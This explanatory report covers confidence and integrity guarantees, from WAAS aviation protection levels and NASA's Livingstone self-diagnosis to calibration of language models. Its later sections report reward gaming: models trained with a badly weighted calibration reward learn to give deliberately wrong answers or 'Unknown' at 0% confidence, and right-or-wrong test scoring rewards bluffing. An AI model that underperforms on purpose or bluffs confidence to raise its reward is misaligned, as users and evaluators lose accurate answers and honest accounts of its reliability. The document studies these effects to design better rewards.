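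The receiver then allows for the positions of the satellites, because the same error in distance can matter a great deal with one arrangement and very little with another. Walter, Enge and Hansen, in *A Proposed Integrity Equation for WAAS MOPS*, set out the reasoning behind a vertical bound of this form:

protection level = 5.33 × √(sum over satellites of (sensitivity × uncertainty)²)

Sensitivity is the vertical error, in metres, caused by a one-metre error in the distance to that satellite. The multiplier is 5.33 because an error that follows a normal distribution (bell curve) exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about once in 10 million times.

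In *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012) give an example of a receiver with eight satellites in view and a protection level of 33.3 metres. The aircraft can use the position because its type of landing approach allows up to 50 metres. If the receiver loses one satellite low on the horizon, the protection level rises to 48.6 metres, which is still acceptable. Above 50 metres, the crew would have to use another method.

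A receiver gives hazardously misleading information when it presents a position as safe to use but the true error is larger than the protection level. With a protection level of 33.3 metres, an error of 40 metres counts, even though the approach could tolerate 50. Walter, Enge and Hansen used an earlier definition that counted only unflagged errors beyond the fixed limit for the approach. Under either definition, a receiver could avoid misleading anyone by always reporting an enormous protection level, but no aircraft could then use it to land. WAAS therefore has to keep its protection levels high enough to be safe but low enough for the service to be available. The target in that earlier work was availability more than 99.9% of the time.

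### Average and case-by-case guarantees

The bound must fail in fewer than about one in 10 million approaches. Walter and colleagues stress that this limit applies to each approach, even at the worst time and place where the service is offered. Extra safety at one airport or time can't make up for a shortfall at another.

Average calibration has no such rule. Suppose that a system is right 95% of the time in clear conditions and 55% in poor ones, meets both equally often, and always states 75% confidence:

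| Conditions | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75% | 95% | Underconfident by 20 points |
| Poor | 75% | 55% | Overconfident by 20 points |
| Both together | 75% | 75% | No gap |

Every answer has the same stated confidence, which matches the overall accuracy, so the ECE is 0. But someone who uses the system only in poor conditions will get wrong answers 45% of the time while expecting 25%. Calculating the calibration error separately for each condition gives 20 points in both.

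A case-by-case guarantee depends on how the tester groups the cases. If the tester could choose the groups after seeing the results, no system could pass, because the group "answers that turned out wrong" always has an accuracy of zero. Walter and colleagues rule out groups defined only by bad luck, such as all the receivers whose random noise happened to line up in the worst direction. They treat conditions that a user could predict, measure or meet repeatedly as separate cases, and allow averaging only over conditions that are both rare and random.

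Storms in the ionosphere, for example, are certain to happen from time to time, so the guarantee must hold during a storm. The start of a storm is rare and unpredictable, so engineers may factor in its low probability for the brief period before the system detects the storm.

### Why the guarantee needs a list of threats

Engineers can't confirm a rate of one failure per 10 million approaches by waiting for failures. Pullen, Walter and Enge calculate in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users* that, for approaches lasting 150 seconds, this rate amounts to one event in 47.5 years.

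Extrapolating from ordinary errors is also risky, because data from different conditions can look like a single normal distribution. Walter and colleagues illustrate this with 2,900 simulated errors that have a standard deviation of 1 and 100 that have a standard deviation of 2. The mixture has a standard deviation of about 1.05, so the usual multiplier gives a bound of about 5.6. Errors from a single normal distribution would exceed this bound once in 10 million times, but errors from the mixture exceed it about once in 6,000.

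Engineers therefore need to know what could cause large errors before they can calculate how often the bound will fail. For WAAS they wrote threat models, which state what each threat is, how large its effects can be and how likely it is. The main categories include:

- errors in a satellite's clock, orbit data or signal
- disturbances in the ionosphere and lower atmosphere
- signals that reach a ground station after reflecting off nearby objects
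- faults in the ground stations' receivers and antennas
- errors that WAAS itself introduces in its calculations or broadcasts

Each threat gets a share of the total allowance of one in 10 million, and engineers must show that the system keeps the threat within that share. Intuition is a poor guide to which faults they can leave out, because even a fault that occurs once a century has about a one in 900,000 chance of occurring in any given hour, more than ten times the whole allowance.

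The original designers of WAAS had not done enough of this work. After concerns arose in late 1999, the Federal Aviation Administration set up a panel of government and outside experts. Over the next two years, the panel changed several components that could not be shown to be safe enough. Walter and colleagues, who describe the panel's work, call threat models its most important lesson and what had been most lacking.

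Their eight-satellite example shows how ordinary testing can miss a fault. When all eight satellites are in use, a 25-metre error in the distance to one of them shifts the calculated height by only about 4 metres, well inside the bound of 33.3 metres. If the receiver loses the low satellite, the same error shifts the height by about 50 metres, more than the new bound of 48.6 metres. The researchers simulated similar faults in 3,724 satellite arrangements. All the errors stayed within their bounds when every satellite was in use, but the results were clearly unsafe after the researchers removed the satellites that had masked the faults. WAAS therefore has to check the individual distances as well as the final position.

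A threat list can be incomplete, like the A330 manufacturer's list of failures, and it can also go out of date. According to Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact*, deliberate jamming and faking of navigation signals has become a significant concern over the past decade. An attacker could also fake the messages that carry the corrections and uncertainties, corrupting the information a receiver uses to calculate its own bound.

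### The cost of guarding against the worst case

WAAS bounds are far wider than typical errors. Pullen and colleagues examined about 4.25 billion position measurements from 2004 to 2010 and found that when the largest errors occurred, the protection level was on average more than five times the error. They estimated that the data contained between 28 million and 140 million independent samples. A bound with a failure rate of exactly one in 10 million would have failed roughly 3 to 14 times in that many samples.

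Walter and Enge worked on both the account of the WAAS panel and this analysis, which is much more critical of case-by-case guarantees. It argues that wide bounds make the service unavailable more often than necessary, and that work on a few extreme scenarios can draw attention away from more likely dangers, such as several similar receivers failing from a common cause. For most users outside aviation, the researchers prefer bounds that average over everything a user can't know in practice. They estimate that this would make the bounds two to five times smaller. For a boat entering a marina, a horizontal bound of 18 metres might shrink to 7.

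The researchers say a full risk analysis would have to confirm those preliminary estimates. An average also protects some users better than others. Signal reflections can repeat at nearly the same time each day, so a ferry that leaves the same dock on the same schedule could meet the same error on every trip, even while the average across all boats stayed within its limit.

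## Machines that reason from a model of themselves, from 1996

Engineers write each built-in test and residual check separately, for faults they have thought of in advance. In the 1990s, computer scientists at NASA's Ames Research Center tried a more general method. They gave the machine's own software a single model of the whole machine, and a general-purpose program used that model to work out what had failed and how to get around it.

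NASA wanted a fleet of cheap space probes, each different from the last. Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, argued that a probe could face too many combinations of failures for programmers to write a response to each one before launch. Their program, Livingstone, used a single model to monitor the hardware, diagnose faults and choose repairs.

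### How Livingstone works

Livingstone's model divides a machine into components. Each component has several modes, some normal and some failed, with rules for how it behaves in each. A valve, for example, can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. No fluid passes through a valve that is closed or stuck closed, but only a valve that isn't stuck will open on command.

The rules use rough categories, such as "low" and "high", instead of exact numbers. They can help identify a broken thruster from the direction in which the spacecraft drifts, but they can't predict how well the spacecraft would fly with that fault. They are also easier to write than exact rules, and they stay true when engineers change small details of the hardware.

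After each command, Livingstone goes through these steps:

1. It predicts from the model what the sensors should read.
2. It compares the predictions with the actual readings.
3. If they disagree, it searches for the likeliest combination of modes that fits the readings.
4. It uses the same model to find the cheapest commands that would restore what the mission needs.

Suppose that a computer tells a closed fuel valve to open. The command goes through a driver, the electronic unit that operates the valve, and a flow sensor should then detect fuel. Instead, the sensor reads zero. With made-up failure rates, the main explanations might be:

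| Explanation | Predicted reading | Fits a reading of zero? | Probability before the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Flow | No | 0.990 |
| The driver needs a reset | Zero | Yes | 0.006 |
| The valve is stuck closed | Zero | Yes | 0.003 |
| The sensor is stuck at zero | Zero | Yes | 0.001 |

Livingstone rejects the first explanation because it contradicts the reading. The other three have a combined probability of 0.010, so the chance that the driver needs a reset is 60%. A reset also uses few resources, so the computer resets the driver and repeats the command. If the reading is still zero, and resets always work, the chance that the valve is stuck rises to 75%, and the best repair is to send fuel by another route. But if an accelerometer shows that the engine is producing thrust, fuel must be flowing, so the flow sensor is at fault.

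This is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of the reading if that explanation is true. This second probability is 1 if the model predicts the reading and 0 if it rules the reading out. Williams and Nayak said that when the model did neither, the probability was difficult to estimate and needed more research.

A real spacecraft has too many combinations of modes to check one by one. Livingstone's test model, based on the Saturn probe Cassini, had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 10⁴³ combinations. The program tries the most likely combination first. If that contradicts the readings, the program identifies the few assumptions that conflict and skips every other combination that contains them. In the valve example, the driver, valve and sensor can't all be working, so the program skips every combination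 in which all three work.

This made the search fast. In seven simulated failures, Livingstone checked between 4 and 16 combinations to make each diagnosis, which took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time. Finding a repair took another 1.6 to 6.1 seconds. It often couldn't narrow the diagnosis to one explanation, because spacecraft carry few sensors to save weight. Williams and Nayak also tested the program on random faults in electronic circuits with up to 3,512 components. For these tests too, they reported how much the program searched and how long it took, but not how often its first choice was the true fault.

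Livingstone can partly handle faults that its designers did not foresee, like the one that the built-in tests missed on Qantas flight 72. Most components in its model have an extra mode called "unknown", which has a low probability and is consistent with any behaviour. The program can therefore conclude that a component has failed in a way that nobody described. But this mode makes no predictions, so it gives little guidance on repairing the component.

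### The Deep Space 1 experiment

NASA tested Livingstone on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998. Livingstone was part of a larger program, Remote Agent, which also had a planner to turn goals sent from the ground into a schedule and an executive to carry out the schedule. Remote Agent took control of the probe on 17 May 1999.

The engineers couldn't count on a real fault during the test, so they simulated faults by feeding false readings to the software. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe three of these faults and the responses they expected:

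- **Camera switch stuck on:** Livingstone suggests further attempts to turn the camera off, then concludes that the switch is permanently stuck. The planner makes a new schedule that leaves the camera on.
- **Device not communicating:** Livingstone recommends resetting the device's connection to the spacecraft's data network.
- **Thruster valve stuck closed:** Livingstone infers from an error in the spacecraft's orientation that one of two valves is stuck. It can't tell which, so it recommends a way of steering that works in either case.

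The camera fault went as planned in flight. But on the morning of 18 May, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule because two processes in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. This deadlock depended on exact timing and had not happened once in thousands of opportunities on the ground. Livingstone could not diagnose the fault because its model described the spacecraft's hardware, not Remote Agent's own software. Engineers found the cause that afternoon.

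The experiment had been stopped with about 70% of its objectives complete. According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, the mission's managers decided not to send a software fix because there had been too little time to test it. Instead, they approved a new six-hour run, which began on 21 May and included three simulated faults.

During that run, a message about the state of the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so Livingstone's record of it became wrong. Bernard and colleagues say that resending the readings at regular intervals could have prevented this. The error was harmless, and the run completed the remaining objectives, which included detecting, isolating and recovering from faults.

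The experiment showed that a program on a working spacecraft could infer a fault from sensor readings and work out a repair. It was weaker evidence that the model was accurate, because the engineers chose false readings to match the faults they were simulating. A real stuck valve might have produced readings that the model did not predict.

The model was also hard to check. Even small changes needed laborious analysis, because people had sometimes built parts of it on conflicting assumptions. Bernard and colleagues found it difficult to specify the limits within which Remote Agent was guaranteed to act correctly, and an engineering-grade self-model needs such limits.

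### Self-aware computing

IBM had a similar ambition for data centres. In 2001 it warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to manage, and proposed systems that would manage themselves. It called this autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that controls heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort.

Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, described a manager program attached to each piece of hardware or software. The manager runs a loop with four stages:

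1. Monitor: collect data about the system and its surroundings.
2. Analyse: work out what the data mean, including whether something is wrong.
3. Plan: choose a response that serves the administrator's goals.
4. Execute: carry it out.

All four stages draw on a shared store of knowledge, which contains the self-model. Kephart and Chess gave the example of an accounting system that installs five new software modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find errors in the output of three of them, and the system returns to its old version. A diagnostic program then uses the system's logs and a map of the dependencies between modules to work out which of the three caused the errors. It sends a report to a programmer, who fixes the module.

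That example was a vision, but IBM also built some of the parts. IBM (2004) described a version of its DB2 database that monitored its own health, warned the administrator of problems and suggested solutions. Another IBM project, LEO, compared the database's estimate of the work needed for each step in a search with the actual work, which is the same idea as a residual. White, Hanson and colleagues reported in *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing* that they had validated many of their ideas in two prototypes. By 2015, researchers had written at least 8,000 papers on autonomic computing, according to Dagstuhl.

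Some of these researchers wanted a stricter definition of self-awareness. Kounev, in *Dagstuhl Seminar "Self-Aware Computing"*, requires a self-aware system to keep learning while it runs and allows its goals to change. Lewis, Chandra and colleagues (2015), in *Architectural Aspects of Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Computing Systems*, also exclude a system that can't update its knowledge, which they regard as the product of an expert's programming. Livingstone only partly meets this standard. It updated its estimate of each component's mode, but people wrote the rules for those modes and only people could change them.

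Lewis and colleagues adapted five levels of self-awareness from the psychologist Ulric Neisser. They applied four of them to an application that chooses among competing online services, whose price and quality vary:

| Level | What the system has information about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | What is acting on it now | Requests arriving from users |
| Interaction | How its actions affect others, and how they respond | How services perform for different groups of users |
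| Time | The past and the likely future | How well each service kept its past promises |
| Goal | Its current aims and limits | Which services are likely to give the required quality |
| Meta-self-awareness | How it uses the other levels | Not used here; it could switch to a better learning method |

A system can have some levels without the others, and higher levels cost more to run.

Lewis and colleagues compared this design with an established three-layer design. They judged that theirs coped better with changes in goals, workload and available services, though it might need more communication between its parts. The comparison was qualitative, based on working through scenarios, and did not measure how accurate the system's information about itself was.

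In *Self-aware Computing Systems*, Lewis summarises the field's shared hypothesis that self-aware systems can better manage trade-offs between goals while they run. Researchers can test this by measuring performance alone. For example, Amir and colleagues describe a program that checked for unexpected results, assessed their cause and chose a response. Even a minimal version helped learning programs recover when the rewards for their actions suddenly changed. But better performance doesn't show how often the program identified the cause correctly.

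### Robots that learn a model of their own body

A robot can also build its self-model by experiment. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. Its software started with a list of the robot's parts but no information about how they fitted together.

The robot first made a random movement and measured how far its body tilted in two directions. The software then created several models of the body that could each explain the measurements. The Future of Things' *Self Modeling Robot* describes how the robot next made the movement on which the models' predictions disagreed most. The software kept the models that predicted the result best, varied them to produce new ones, and repeated the process.

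Choosing movements this way makes each one more informative. Suppose two models both predict a tilt of 5° when the robot lifts its left front leg, but when it lifts the right one, one model predicts 2° and the other 20°. Lifting the right leg is more informative because the measured tilt will probably eliminate one of the models. In tests that allowed 16 movements, the method found the correct arrangement of parts more often than methods that chose movements at random.

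The software then used the best model to develop a gait in simulation, and the robot tried it on the floor. When the researchers removed part of one leg, the robot's measurements stopped matching the model's predictions. The software revised its models to fit the new measurements and produced a different gait.

The robot had no fault code for a missing leg part. It could recover because its models could represent a body with a shorter leg. Those models consisted of solid parts and joints, so they couldn't represent other kinds of fault, such as a failing battery.

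Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, replaced the list of parts with video. Their robots moved in front of a camera, and neural networks learned from a short recording to predict the body's shape and position after a given motor command. The robots used these predictions to plan movements, detect damage and recover from it. This self-model needs less information from its designers, but it still covers only the body and its movement, which they chose to have it predict.

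### Robots that estimate their own competence

A robot with an accurate model of its body may still be unable to do a particular job. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, set out a method for estimating this called factorized machine self-confidence. It divides a robot's confidence into five factors, because a single number would not show the reason for a low score:

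- Outcome assessment: are the likely results good enough?
- Solver quality: how good is the program that chooses the robot's actions?
- Model quality: how well does the robot's model match the real world?
- Alignment quality: does the robot's version of the task match what its user wants?
- Past experience: how has the robot done on similar tasks?

The method is designed for robots that plan with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists possible situations, the actions available in each, the chances of each result and the rewards. To assess outcomes, the robot simulates the task many times in this model and compares the results with a standard set by a person. One version of the score compares the average margin above the standard with the average margin below it:

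score = average amount above the standard ÷ average amount below the standard

Both averages cover all the runs, and a run that misses the standard counts as zero in the top one. Suppose a delivery robot has 30 minutes for a trip. In 1,000 simulated trips, it arrives 10 minutes early 900 times and 20 minutes late 100 times. The averages are 9 minutes early and 2 minutes late, so the score is 4.5. If the 900 successful trips were only one minute early, the score would fall to 0.45. The robot is on time in 90% of trips in both cases, but in the second a small delay would make most of them late.

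Solver quality matters because a robot often has too little time to find the best plan. The method estimates how well the robot's planner would perform compared with a trusted one. It uses a separate model to predict the result without running the slower planner each time.

Israelsen and colleagues worked out these two factors in detail and tested them in simulation, where the scores changed with task difficulty and planner quality as intended. The other three factors are less developed. This gap is important because outcome assessment relies on the robot's own model of the world. If the model leaves out ice on the road, every simulated trip will too, and the robot may be highly confident of a trip it can't complete, an error that only the model quality factor could reveal.

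### Why this approach does not transfer to large neural networks

In all these methods, people supply the model or choose its form. NASA's engineers wrote the modes of each valve and switch. Bongard and colleagues chose models made of solid parts and joints, and Israelsen and colleagues assumed a list of situations, actions and rewards. Each choice determines which faults the self-model can represent.

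Nobody can write a similar model for a large language model. Engineers designed the valve, so they can state what it should do and how it might fail. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted automatically. Most of those numbers have no known individual function, so engineers can't define normal and failed modes for each or predict what it should be doing at a given moment.

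The structure of these networks is a further obstacle. *Self-awareness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Esterle, Dutt and colleagues, 2023) says that self-awareness depends on loops in which a system examines its own behaviour and uses the result to change it. It reports Lewis and Sarkadi's argument that feed-forward networks, which pass information through their layers in one direction, have no such loop. Developers can add one by feeding a language model's answer back to it for checking, as many agents do, but this doesn't supply a standard to check against. Livingstone could compare a reading of zero with the flow its model predicted, whereas a language model checking its own answer has no separate, engineer-written account of what a correctly working network would have produced.

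Any self-model in a language model must therefore come mainly from training, and researchers have to find out by experiment what it contains and how accurate it is.

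## Confidence in single answers, 2017 to 2026

A neural network that labels images gives every possible label a probability, so each of its answers comes with a confidence. For years this confidence matched how often the networks were right fairly well, but it stopped doing so as they became larger and more accurate.

### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old five-layer design with a 110-layer network on the same set of images, which had 100 possible labels. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%. On most of the other image and text datasets tested, ECE was between 4% and 10%.

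"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017) offered a plausible but unproven explanation for overconfidence. Training rewards a network for giving a high probability to the right label. Once the network labels almost every training image correctly, it can gain more reward only by becoming more confident. In one network, this late stage of training reduced the error rate on new images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities less accurate.

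The remedy was simple. A network first gives each option a raw score and then converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, T, before the conversion:

probability of option k = exp(zₖ ÷ T) ÷ (sum over all options j of exp(zⱼ ÷ T))

Here zₖ is the raw score of option k. Suppose three options score 4, 2 and 0. With T = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. With T = 2, they are 67%, 24% and 9%. The first option still ranks highest, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same.

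Engineers choose the value of T that makes the correct labels most probable on a set of examples the network did not train on. This cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers fitted those examples too closely and raised ECE to 25.5%.

Temperature scaling assumes that new questions resemble the ones used to choose T. Both accuracy and calibration get worse when the data change, according to a 2019 comparison cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). The method is still in use. Kumaran and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) lists it among the ways to correct a language model from outside. But temperature scaling needs the model's raw scores, which companies often don't release for their best models.

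### Asking a language model whether it is right

Guo and colleagues had found that larger image networks were worse calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic, found the opposite trend in language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, calibration improved with size, and the largest models were well calibrated. However, replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

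Most questions don't come with options. If a model could write either "Washington" or "George Washington", the probability of each wording is lower than the probability that the answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues used two measures that avoid this problem:

- **P(True)** is the probability that a particular answer is true. The model writes an answer, then receives a second question asking whether that answer is true or false. The measure is the probability it gives to "true".
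- **P(IK)**, short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly, estimated from the question alone. The researchers added a small output to the network and trained it to predict how often the model's answers were right. If 15 of 20 answers to a question were right, for example, the target was 75%.

P(True) could separate right answers from wrong ones, although models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. It worked better when the prompt included several other answers the model had given to the same question. P(IK) rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint.

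A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the estimate probably contained some information specific to the model.

Later research has confirmed the basic result, though its limits remain. According to Liu and colleagues, leading models can predict their own success better than chance, but models are especially poor at judging the difficulty of hard or unfamiliar tasks. P(True) requires access to a model's probabilities, so researchers studying commercial models now often ask them to state their confidence in words or numbers.

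### Four ways to obtain a confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each. Averaging these probabilities over an answer gives an estimate of the model's confidence in it. This takes almost no extra computation but requires access to the probabilities. The estimate is less reliable for models that reason before answering, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it. The probability is then high even if the reasoning was wrong.

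Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, which adds only a few tokens to the reply. But the model generates that number as text, like the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* argues that models learn how people express confidence, not how often they themselves are right. The wording of the request can also affect the number.

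One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. If it gives the same date in eight out of ten answers, its estimated confidence in that date is 80%. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and software must recognise when different wordings mean the same thing. This method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

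A probe is a small formula that estimates confidence from the network's internal activity. It takes little computation to run, but researchers need access to the network and a set of its answers marked right or wrong. It may also learn patterns that hold only for the kind of question in that set.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these methods on an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers had trained the model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and also tested it on six unfamiliar question sets. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

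| Method | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Stated number | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

Token probabilities were far too high but ranked the answers best, so a correction such as temperature scaling might have made them useful. The probe had a low ECE on familiar questions mainly because its average confidence was about right. It barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and most of its ECE advantage disappeared on unfamiliar questions. This was a simple probe on one small model, and better probes exist.

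### What later training does to calibration

Pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, favours calibration. If a model systematically gave some continuations too much probability, lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training pushes them down.

Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike pre-training, this stage does not inherently encourage calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pre-training but poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning.

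Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked miscalibrated, but that changing the temperature made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. In those cases, the training had mostly changed the scale of the probabilities. Changing the temperature can correct the scale, but it can't restore information that the scores no longer contain.

Since then, developers have made heavy use of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, typically giving 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Damani and colleagues measured how this training affects stated confidence. On HotpotQA, it raised accuracy from 40% to 63% and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.53 to 0.37. ECE fell because accuracy moved closer to 100%. A model with 63% accuracy would get the same ECE by stating 100% confidence in every answer. On the unfamiliar questions,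 where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

In one study that Liu and colleagues review, long reasoning improved a model's answers but weakened its ability to tell which of them were right. Training small models on the reasoning of larger ones had the same drawback.

### Why tests reward bluffing

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model that wants the highest score should never say "I don't know", because even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for declining. Developers compete on these tests, so they have a reason to build models that guess.

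The solution is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

This is positive only when p is above 75%. At 90%, answering earns 0.6 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6. For any threshold t, the penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above t is t ÷ (1 − t), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%.

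Some exams for people already work this way, including India's entrance tests for engineering and medicine. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding the threshold and the penalty to the instructions of existing AI tests. A model could then adjust to each threshold, and a tester could check whether it did. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model and a bold one may each be behaving sensibly for a different penalty.

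*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) takes the other approach in testing systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 80%, but doesn't tell the systems about the penalty. The test therefore measures how they behave when ordinary customers use them, rather than how well they can follow a scoring rule.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, concludes that no model will ever be 100% accurate, because some questions have no available answer, but that models can avoid false answers by declining to answer.

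### A reward for honest confidence

A penalty for wrong answers trains a model to answer only when its confidence is above one threshold. Many users need the confidence itself, because a doctor and a quiz player would set different thresholds. Developers can train a model to state its confidence accurately by subtracting the squared error of that confidence from the model's reward.

Let q be the stated confidence and p the true probability that the answer is right. A right answer counts as 1, so its squared error is (1 − q)². A wrong answer counts as 0, so its squared error is q². The average error is therefore:

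p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the confidence the model outputs. The first term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the error is smallest, and the reward highest, when the stated confidence equals the true probability. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 70% gives an average error of 0.21, 50% or 90% gives 0.25, and 100% gives 0.30.

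This rule has a loophole if developers use it alone. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence has no error at all. Damani and colleagues closed the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − squared error

The average reward is then p² − (q − p)². Honest confidence (q = p) still gives the highest reward, p², which grows with the chance of being right. The reward is therefore highest when the model gives the best answer it can find and reports its real chance of being right.

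If developers double the squared-error penalty but not the reward for a correct answer, a model can score better by giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence than by trying. A model that tries, and reports its true chance p of being correct, scores p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. When p is 30%, it loses 0.12 points on average, while the wrong answer loses nothing.

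Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models do learn this trick. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs missing:

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Point for a right answer only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
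| Point minus squared error | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Point minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled error, the model lost more than half its accuracy on hard questions but much less on easy ones, as the calculation predicts. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

The penalty rule and the squared error are closely related. In a general form of the penalty rule, a model answers only when its stated confidence is at least t, gaining 1 − t if it is right and losing t if it is wrong. At a threshold of 75%, it gains 0.25 or loses 0.75, which is the earlier rule of plus 1 and minus 3 divided by four. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that averaging this score over every threshold from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training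 with their squared-error reward therefore, in effect, trains a model for all of these penalties at once.

### Results of training for calibration

Damani and colleagues called their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For a third of the questions, those paragraphs included both of the ones needed to answer, for another third only one, and for the rest neither. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence.

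| | Ordinary training | Calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar questions | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, familiar | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, familiar | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, unfamiliar | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, unfamiliar | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It contributed more to this improvement than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they asked the ordinary model to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

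The model's confidence was still sometimes inconsistent. When it gave several different answers to an unfamiliar question, only one of which could be right, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

Tan and colleagues found similar benefits in three other small models. They also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence by different amounts. These rewards still favour honesty, but a model that can't be perfectly calibrated will tend to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. A developer of a medical system could use such a reward to favour underconfidence.

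*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the mathematics shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but not whether training will find it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives an example from training a 14-billion-parameter model with a similar reward. After 437 training steps, the model still stated an average confidence of 91% to 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers adjusted the training only lightly, so a more careful attempt might have worked.

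Training the model to state a probe's estimates as its own confidence worked better, reducing ECE to 0.031 on familiar questions. This suggests that the network already contained useful information about its errors but needed training to put it into words. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead rewards calibration using the confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

### How recent commercial models score

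The experiments above used small models that researchers could retrain. Outsiders studying commercial models usually have to rely on the models' stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered physical reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

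They used the Brier score, which is the average squared error from the calculation above. A perfect score is zero, and guessing at random among four options with a stated confidence of 25% each time scores 0.1875.

| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
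| Random guessing at 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing at 25%, even though several of them were reasonably accurate. Overconfidence lowered their scores more than their knowledge raised them.

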